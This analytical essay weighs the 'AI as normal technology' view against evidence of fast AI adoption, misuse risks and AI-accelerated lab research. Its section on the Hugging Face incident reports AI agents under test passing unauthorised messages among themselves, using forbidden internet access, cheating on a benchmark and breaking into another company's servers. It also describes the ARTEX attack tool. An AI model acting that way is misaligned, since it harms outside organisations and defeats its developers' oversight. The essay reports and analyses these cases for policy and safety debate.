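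His evidence is mostly a series of surveys. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This matches his impression of colleagues in the San Francisco area, who type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Among programmers surveyed, 62% already used AI to help them code, and among government employees surveyed, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

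He doesn't give sample sizes or the wording of the questions, and the legal figure looks especially doubtful. Bick and colleagues list the ten US occupations that used generative AI most at work between August 2025 and May 2026, and the tenth has a rate of 78.2%. Lawyers are not on the list, although a rate of 79% would have put them there, provided at least 20 of them took part. Perhaps the older study covered a wider group or counted more kinds of AI.

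Other entries on the same list support Alexander. Personal financial advisers, who advise people on consequential decisions, are at 79.7%, as are chief executives. Licensed practical nurses are near the bottom, at 10.4%, probably because so much of their work is physical.

In early October, 27.6% of health care firms used AI, compared with 24.6% of American businesses overall, according to Kent Applied. This doesn't fit the expectation that heavily regulated sectors adopt last. However, the health care category includes child care, and a clinic counts as a user even if it only uses AI to draft marketing emails.

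Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, saying he mostly talked past them, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* does respond to this kind of evidence. They argue that even in high-risk professions, most tasks are mundane. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They think seeking such second opinions is sensible, because an unreliable system can still be good at spotting errors, and they expect malpractice liability and professional codes to keep doctors from handing the decision to AI.

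The difference between 12% and 76% is far too large to be due to chance. The surveys probably measured different things, since a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT is using it for a clinical decision but not for a diagnosis. Both describe doctors in about 2024, when AI systems were much weaker, so neither is a good guide to how doctors use AI at the end of 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply more broadly that people can have access to AI without using it, and can use it lightly without reorganising their work. They report that almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. But they also report that use of these models jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that selected one automatically. Most people had apparently never learned to choose the better model,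 and the switch removed the need to. At least part of the delay therefore came from the product's design, which a company can change quickly, rather than from slow human habits.

That doesn't answer the second half of their reply. A lawyer who gets better answers from the same chat window still works in the same firm, with the same division of labour and way of charging clients. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still based their forecast for jobs on how slowly such arrangements change. In the 2025 guide, they had promised a separate in-depth analysis of the speed of diffusion.

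Alexander rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, he points out, yet it has changed how they shop. His most dramatic example is the tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. Several news outlets reported that AI might have produced the rates, because four popular chatbots suggested much the same calculation when users asked how to set tariffs. The government denied it. The resemblance is weak evidence, since an official in a hurry could have thought of the same simple formula. Still, Alexander's logic is sound, because a single chatbot session could influence a decision that affects the whole world economy while adding almost nothing to the total hours of use.

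Hours are therefore the right measure for productivity and jobs, where the total effect depends on how much work changes, but a poor measure of AI's influence on consequential decisions. To measure that influence, we would need to know how many of those decisions involved AI and how often its advice changed the outcome. The surveys on both sides of this argument don't include that information.

### Old models with chatbots around them

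Staff can use general AI without any decision by their employer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. At least 5% of firms therefore had staff using AI but reported no use in a business function. The true share is higher, because some firms had adopted AI though their workers didn't use it for their tasks, and managers don't always know what their staff are doing.

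Use of this kind isn't necessarily forbidden. The Tribune reports that, in the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% of the small-business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. Alexander's claim that people often use chatbots against company policy is plausible, but he gives no figure for it.

Suppose a county court has used the same regression formula to score defendants for 15 years. An officer reads each defendant's file, enters ten facts and passes the score to a judge. The officer now asks a chatbot to summarise the file first. If the chatbot gets one of the ten facts wrong in 2% of cases, and the officer notices half of those errors, then 100 of every 10,000 defendants have a wrong fact in their score. An audit that tested only the formula would miss these errors, because the formula hasn't changed. The prosecutor may also have used AI to draft the case for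 detention, and the defence lawyer may have used it to look for weaknesses in that case.

Narayanan and Kapoor would be right to list this court as a user of decades-old statistics, and Alexander would be right that AI had reached its work. The chatbot only gives advice, in that a person remains responsible for what happens next, whereas a system that set bail by itself would be making an automated decision. Nearly all of Alexander's evidence about professionals concerns advice, while the essay's passage on regression concerns official tools that make predictions about people. A chatbot can spread through advisory work in months while the official tools hardly change.

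The distinction depends on what people do with the advice. A doctor who asks for possible objections to a treatment plan and then weighs them is still making the decision. An officer who asked the chatbot whom to release and followed its answer in 99 cases out of 100 would have come close to automating the decision, even if the officer was still the decision-maker under the court's procedures. To tell how far people rely on the advice, a researcher would have to compare it with their decisions, case by case.

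The safety argument for slow diffusion also applies unevenly in this court. A vendor who wanted to replace the regression with a transformer would have to show that the new model worked on the county's defendants, which could take years. But the officer could start using the chatbot this afternoon, without anyone testing how accurately it summarises a criminal record.

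## Which AI risks need few users?

Slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on wide use. AI can't cause mass unemployment until employers across the economy use it in place of workers. But a criminal group can start using AI to try to break into a hospital's computers the day it gets a capable system, even if hospitals, courts and banks adopt AI slowly.

It therefore makes sense to sort AI risks by the smallest number of people or organisations that would have to use AI before the harm could occur.

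| Pathway | Minimum adopters | Other requirements | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | One person or group | A vulnerable target, and defences that fail | Criminals have used AI tools in real attacks |
| Biological misuse | One person or small group | Materials, equipment and practical skill | A trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI |
| Unauthorised action by a system under test | One developer | Weak containment and late detection | The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, with limited damage |
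| Mass job loss | Employers of much of the workforce | Too few new jobs to replace the old ones | Small effects so far, concentrated in a few occupations |
| Failure of a shared system | Many organisations with the same model or supplier | A common fault or attack, and no fallback | Precedents from older automated systems |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Most major economic, cultural and political institutions | People who can't or won't reverse the change | So far a scenario |

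A low minimum doesn't make a harm likely, because the other requirements may be hard to meet. Nor does it make wider access harmless. Suppose each person with access to a dangerous system has a one in 10 million chance of carrying out a successful attack with it. If N people have access, the probability of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^N

This comes to 63% for 10 million users and 10% for one million, assuming that attackers take up the technology at the same rate as everyone else. Slow adoption would then protect society quite well. But if all the would-be attackers are among the first million users, the probability is already 63% once those million have adopted it, however long the other nine million take.

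### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, found a good deal of support for the normal technology view. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, US unemployment was still below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose work had recently seemed easy to automate. But he also took seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself, as no earlier technology had. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". According to Kapoor and Narayanan's (2026) reply, published on 21 May, he thought AI's risks were particularly abnormal because some of them emerge without even the developers knowing.

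Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the reply that attackers can skip organisational adoption, so by their own account slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse. Narayanan was less careful in his earlier interview with Persuasion, where he spoke of many bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its impacts, "both good and bad". The May essay is the better guide to their position on misuse because it deals specifically with attackers.

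Their argument about misuse instead depends on the balance between attack and defence. One example they give is software that finds flaws in other software. They point out that such tools have existed for years, work on a scale no person could match, and have been free for anyone to download, including criminals. Defenders had an advantage in using the tools because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and the tools became a core part of defence.

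Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that such transitions went smoothly. In the early years of the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

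The two sides also disagree about what governments should do. Thompson's essay implies support for what he calls extraordinary regulations, which would stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal government processes. They doubt that such measures could keep dangerous capabilities from attackers for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Developers sell access to their best systems online, and others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore put the gap between frontier capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

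That estimate is hard to reconcile with any general claim that society has decades to adapt. The economy may take decades to reorganise around AI, but by Kapoor and Narayanan's own figures, a dangerous capability reaches almost anyone who wants it within months. Their optimism about misuse depends on defences being good enough by then.

### Cyberattacks by small groups

Criminals are already using AI agents. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program made for testing computer security. It connects existing AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, to hacking tools. According to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarized a Washington Post article, the operators choose the targets and the software works out how to reach them. Hackers used it to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another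 attack, hackers broke into a cloud backup provider and used its connections to customers to try to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 environments. The developer removed the program from the code-hosting site GitHub in October, but criminals already had it.

In the same article, David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said that more than 30 AI agents took 14 minutes to overwhelm one company's defences, steal its data and lock its files for ransom.

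These reports are second-hand, and 2,250 is the number of attempted break-ins, not successful ones. Hackers also stole data on this scale long before AI agents existed. But the attacks show that this pathway requires little adoption. The operators didn't have to retrain a workforce, satisfy a regulator or wait for their victims to start using AI.

The attackers did benefit from the spread of an older technology: so many organisations had connected their systems to the backup provider that it was a valuable target. A cyberattack may need only one group with AI, but the damage depends on how many organisations rely on the supplier it hits.

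Developers' own tests give some idea of what the systems can do. The ExploitGym benchmark gives an AI agent software with a specified flaw to exploit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July 2026 none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, so at least one model had done so for each of the other 700. That isn't any single model's success rate, and some of the answers may have come from cheating. Because the benchmark supplies the flaw, even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could find its own way through a well-defended network.

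The normal-technology reply has force here because an attacker needs more than a capable model. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that security experts think established security measures and policy choices can largely control the risks. If a company limits what each account can reach, an intruder who steals one password gets only a small part of its data, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. This is persuasive for organisations that take such precautions, but much less reassuring for the schools and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan describe as under-defended, and an attacker can choose which of them to target.

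### Biological misuse and its physical steps

A biological attack could also start with one person or a small group, but AI can supply only part of what they would need. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers. An attacker would still have to get materials, gain access to specialised equipment and apply practical skills that people learn mostly by doing laboratory work.

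In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. The trial found no significant difference on its main outcome among 153 participants between those with AI and those without. This is the best direct evidence for the bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, because it tested what people could do in a laboratory rather than how well a model answered biology questions.

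However, a trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect. If the participants were split evenly into two groups and 10% of those without AI succeeded, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 27% of those with AI succeeded, but only about a 15% chance if 15% did. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, and it tested novices, so it can't show how much AI would help someone who already has laboratory training.

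AI's contribution can be important even though the physical steps make success unlikely. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 20% chance of working out what to do, a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 50% chance of then causing serious harm. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of success. If AI raised the first figure to 80% and changed nothing else, the chance of success would quadruple to 0.4%.

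The attempt would still almost certainly fail, which is the main point of the normal-technology reply. But it would be four times as likely to succeed, and more people might try if they thought they had a chance. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many attempts there are and how many people a successful one could kill, and nobody knows either number. If AI also became good at teaching practical laboratory skills, it would raise the third figure too, which would greatly weaken the reply. New trials with current models would therefore be much more useful than further argument about the old trials.

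The multiplication also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for defences at the later steps. Screening that halved an attacker's chance of obtaining materials would halve the total risk, whether or not the attacker used AI.

### A system under test: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test was a form of internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own AI systems inside the company, whether or not it releases them. OpenAI wanted to measure how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

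In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp the significance of the messages, according to OpenAI, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

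Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack.

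Wijk and colleagues concluded that the break-in seems to have been mainly an effort to learn how the test was scored. Early accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the answers. Many of the agents had been working on tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

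The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with the platform's public models and datasets. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products, although agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI connected its agents to it.

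This required only one organisation to use the AI system. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, played a smaller part, but during OpenAI's tests, not during customer use. One adopter was also enough to run hundreds of cooperating agents, so the number of adopters is a poor guide to the scale on which AI can act.

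The incident casts doubt on the claim that risks arise mainly from deployment, at least if deployment means release to customers. OpenAI later measured a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test and found that it could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT in normal use. A system can therefore be more dangerous inside the laboratory than as a product. The claim could still hold if internal use counts as deployment, but deployment can then happen without any of the delays that slow diffusion.

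The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The known damage was to data and computer systems. The agents were seeking information about a test, and their activity dropped once many of their runs had ended. To cause a catastrophe, agents would have to do far greater damage before anyone stopped them or keep going after their developer tried to shut them down, and these agents did neither.

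But that outcome may have been partly luck. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, writes that Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the agents stopped running. The investigators couldn't determine why they stopped, but thought OpenAI had probably ended those agents' evaluations without realising what the agents were doing. About 10% of the activity logs were missing, and OpenAI didn't give the investigators access to the model mainly responsible, so some of what happened may never be known.

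Experts disagreed about whom or what to blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, stressed that the attack was more autonomous than any earlier use of a language model in cyber operations. Cools is right that people were responsible, but switching off the safeguards would have mattered much less with a weaker model.

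Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. It also concedes that control isn't a solved problem and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. This is a good answer to anyone who takes the incident as proof that people can't control AI. But it makes safety depend on how careful a handful of developers are, so it doesn't show that slow diffusion protects people from such incidents.

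One of the investigators was more worried and, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we'll get. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two other incidents that came to light later, one in May involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Since several incidents happened within months, the attack was probably not a freak accident, though this doesn't show how much worse the next one could be.

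Hugging Face's experience also complicates the history of flaw-finding tools, in which defenders had the same tools as attackers. The company wanted to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. The safeguards had briefly hindered the victim, while the attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards.

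### Risks that need wide adoption

Slow adoption reduces the risk of mass job loss more than it reduces other AI risks. Employers usually have to use AI before they can replace their own workers with it, and most still use it lightly. American workers reported in 2026 that AI saved them about 2% of all working hours. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, they would have cut only about 2% of their labour.

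People can lose work before AI can do their whole job. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI can't perform any job from 2022 end to end, not even a translator's. Yet the April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists translators and copywriters among the few occupations that had already seen substantial job losses. If AI produces the first draft, fewer translators can do the same amount of work. A few adopters could also destroy jobs across an industry by using AI to take customers from their competitors. Mass job loss would therefore usually, though not always, come from wide adoption.

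Relying on a shared model or supplier becomes dangerous when many organisations do it. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in 20. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one good applicant in 8,000. If they use the same model and so make the same mistakes, all three will refuse one in 20.

Old narrow models can create this dependence as easily as new ones. Hundreds of American hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis model and got the same faults. In finance, automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the circuit breakers that followed, which interrupt trading, as an example of how regulators can respond to new uses of AI. The best reply from the normal-technology view is that people usually find and repair such weaknesses after a failure. That works as long as society can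 absorb the first failure, which outside attackers may cause. Kahn reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned finance officials that frontier AI could destabilise the connected global financial system, particularly by making cyberattacks faster, larger and cheaper. That danger requires many interdependent institutions, but only a few attackers need to have AI.

The gradual loss of human influence is the risk that needs the widest adoption. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes it, and *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and criticises that account. In this scenario, as AI systems become more capable than human experts, they replace people first in work and then in economic decisions. AI-generated material comes to shape culture, perhaps by exploiting human weaknesses. Governments run by AI work efficiently but no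 longer need citizens to take part. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests without any AI system having to seize power, and the change becomes practically irreversible.

Slow adoption wouldn't prevent this scenario, which is gradual anyway, but it would give people longer to notice and object. Jedlička thinks they would. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only the feedback that makes the problem worse and for imagining a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is the strongest reply from a normal-technology standpoint, because it treats people and institutions as able to change the course of a technology. It is less convincing where refusing AI puts an organisation at a disadvantage. A company that prefers human managers may not survive if its competitors do better without them, and officials may go on signing decisions long after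 they have stopped questioning the advice behind them.

Jedlička also describes a danger that requires no adoption. People act on what they expect, and their actions can make a false belief come true. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. He argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists. Similarly, employers who expected AI to take over junior work could stop hiring graduates years before they had a system capable of that work.

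## Can AI research inside laboratories create risk before wide adoption?

An AI developer can use a new system in its own research as soon as training ends. Some researchers think this could lead to dangerous systems long before banks and hospitals have replaced their old models. They describe a loop in which the developer uses its best system to write code, run experiments and look for more efficient ways to train AI. With better training methods, the developer can train a more capable system on the same chips. It then uses the new system for the research, which leads to the next improvement sooner.

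Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to develop its next system, and each new system makes the laboratory's research 50% faster. The systems after that take 8 months, then just over 5, then less than 4. The laboratory develops four systems in about 29 months instead of 48. A hospital that chose a sepsis model at the start would probably still be using it, while the laboratory could have systems far more capable than any the hospital had considered.

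But improvements tend to get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. If each generation also takes 50% more work than the last, the two effects cancel out and every system takes 12 months, even if AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a machine able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. The paper defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips, and examines when this would happen.

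### Why laboratories adopt their own systems quickly

Most of the barriers that keep old models in use in courts and hospitals don't exist inside an AI company. Engineers who want to use their employer's newest system don't need a supplier's contract or a regulator's approval, and they need hardly any training. They often find out within hours whether new code works, and if an experiment fails, they usually only have to run it again. For these reasons, AI Futures Project argues that worries about slow diffusion apply much less inside AI laboratories.

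At the start of 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Ramp's median customer spent about $16 per employee on AI in all of October. OpenAI's real costs are lower because it doesn't pay customer prices for its own systems, but its researchers still use AI far more intensively than employees at Ramp's median customer.

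Computing power still limits research, because testing each idea requires it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a researcher spends five days writing an experiment that then runs for ten, an agent that writes it in an hour shortens the project from fifteen days to about ten, making it only one and a half times as fast. Some improvements in training also help mainly in very large training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could run out of ways to benefit from such improvements.

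Slow diffusion outside the laboratory can slow research inside it, because a company that earns less from customers has less to spend on computing. At present this effect is weak because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, investors pay for much of what AI laboratories spend. It would become stronger if investors became less willing to do so.

Verification also limits the loop. An agent can easily check whether a change makes a program run faster, but it is much harder to check whether a new neural network design is better in general. AI may therefore speed up only some parts of the research. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI eliminates the cost of one, training still costs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts that end when the part AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

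People are also a bottleneck. In a study of its own workforce, Anthropic found that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A developer could remove this bottleneck by letting agents proceed without approval, but it would then know less about what they were doing.

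### What the laboratories report

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the companies that sell the systems.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by Claude, its own AI system. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. On more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

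The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Claude models were assessing Claude's own contribution. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise since February.

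The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude collaborates on a much larger share of the work, so the time it saves there probably matters more.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements, and its definition includes no minimum success rate. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents write. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher,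 still under human supervision, by March 2028.

Neither company's claim shows how much faster progress has become. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised the company's February report, which covered earlier systems. METR warned that staff surveys on this subject are hard to calibrate, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

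The best outside evidence is a study METR published on 5 November 2026, for which Anthropic had given it unreleased test results, data on computing power and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's systems were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as Diario Popular reports in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Its overall range was 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty, and found that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

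If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than a doubling, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's August statement. But the baseline is a period when staff already used some AI, so the speedup over using no AI would be larger. Anthropic may have passed the doubling by now.

METR's study is independent, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The tests also covered tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even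 so, METR's estimate is much more credible than Anthropic's informal staff polls, in which some people thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues give a condition for the second:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1

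The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI systems on a single scale. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a given level of capability requires) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is 1. They also estimate that a system gains about 6.5 index points when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The loop therefore sustains itself if each index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

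Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when the benefits of AI for engineers were still uncertain. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. The researchers think the engineers overestimated the benefit, so the true figure is probably lower.

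At 9%, the product in the condition is about 0.56. A 1% increase in research effort would then improve AI enough to add another 0.56% to research effort, then 0.32%, and so on. These additions shrink, and the total increase comes to about 2.3%. So a loop that can't sustain itself can still more than double the long-run effect of hiring staff and buying chips. METR's finding about the pace at Anthropic is compatible with such a loop.

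The conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. That is below the 9% from the engineers' survey, so the condition would be met. If AI had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point and the condition would still fail. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the gain per point is rising. Their result is a reason to doubt that AI progress was already self-sustaining in September 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

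They also distinguish narrow from broad acceleration. AI might improve rapidly at software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and slowly at work such as judging whether a child is safe at home. The economy would then change much less than people would expect from the laboratory's test scores. Narrow acceleration is less reassuring about misuse and loss of control, because an agent needs the same skill with software to break into other people's computers.

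### The dispute over self-improvement

If AI takes over its own improvement, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to what follows. This is the most important point on which AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. The project's team expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and produce systems that make today's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Laboratories would have these systems first and could use them to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. On this view, electrification was delayed 40 years because people solve such problems slowly, and AI would not face the same delay once it did most of the solving.

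Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars took two decades to develop because learning on real roads is dangerous. AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data the software needed. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems' technical design. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that new knowledge about medicine or society often requires experiments on people and organisations. Society limits those experiments because failures can do serious harm, and a better algorithm doesn't remove that limit. Anthropic takes self-improvement very seriously, but concedes that even a system that improved itself couldn't learn what a drug does over decades of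 use without waiting, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The driving example can also be used to argue against AI Futures Project. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash in every 100 million miles. A tester would need about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that an AI driver is no worse. Learning faster wouldn't shorten the test. A government could accept weaker evidence, such as simulations, but that would be a political decision.

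Narayanan and Kapoor expected the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. They also doubted that more research would mean more progress, because AI researchers have tended to crowd around popular ideas. AI Futures Project replies that its own forecast is also gradual, but very fast. Events since then support both descriptions. AI has taken over research at Anthropic in stages, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but the share of research it leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

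Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about hospitals and courts, where proving a system safe takes time however capable it is. Their argument is much weaker for software research, because a laboratory can run its own experiments without asking anyone's permission.

### Does internal use count as deployment?

The Hugging Face incident is an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that risks arise mainly from deployment, unless internal use counts as deployment. They could reply that "mainly" allows for exceptions, and that this one did little known damage. That fairly describes the harms so far, but it is no reason to expect the same of much more capable systems.

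Deployment could mean any use of a system to do real work. That fits the essay's own definitions, which count a single firm's decision to use a technology as adoption. This broad meaning preserves the premise but removes the delay, because a developer can start using a system the day it finishes training it.

The essay also concludes from the premise that the speed of progress in AI methods isn't directly relevant to AI's impacts. That follows only while new methods must go through a long process of product development and adoption before they are used. Laboratory staff may use a better method almost at once, so faster progress in methods can put more capable agents to work there within weeks.

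Even the broad meaning of deployment leaves some cases out. Some of OpenAI's agents gained internet access they were forbidden to have during training, before anyone had given them real work. A definition of deployment that included this would also cover most of development.

Slow diffusion can delay the benefits of a powerful AI system without delaying all of its risks. A system that could design better drugs helps no patient until companies have tested and made the drugs and doctors have prescribed them. But an agent can break into a hospital's computers without any of those steps.

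Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in a July commentary for Fortune that AI companies should therefore face oversight of their internal operations as well as their products, as laboratories that handle deadly pathogens and plants that use toxic chemicals already do. In her view, tests before release do not cover the extensive use that companies make of their best systems beforehand. She would start by running the existing tests on a company's most capable internal systems at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. In the longer run, governments could place resident examiners inside AI companies, as they do in major banks.

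Regular testing would close much of the gap, but its value depends on the pace of research. If a laboratory improves its systems twice as fast as before, three months between tests allow as much progress as six months used to. It might be better to test after a fixed increase in capability than at fixed intervals.

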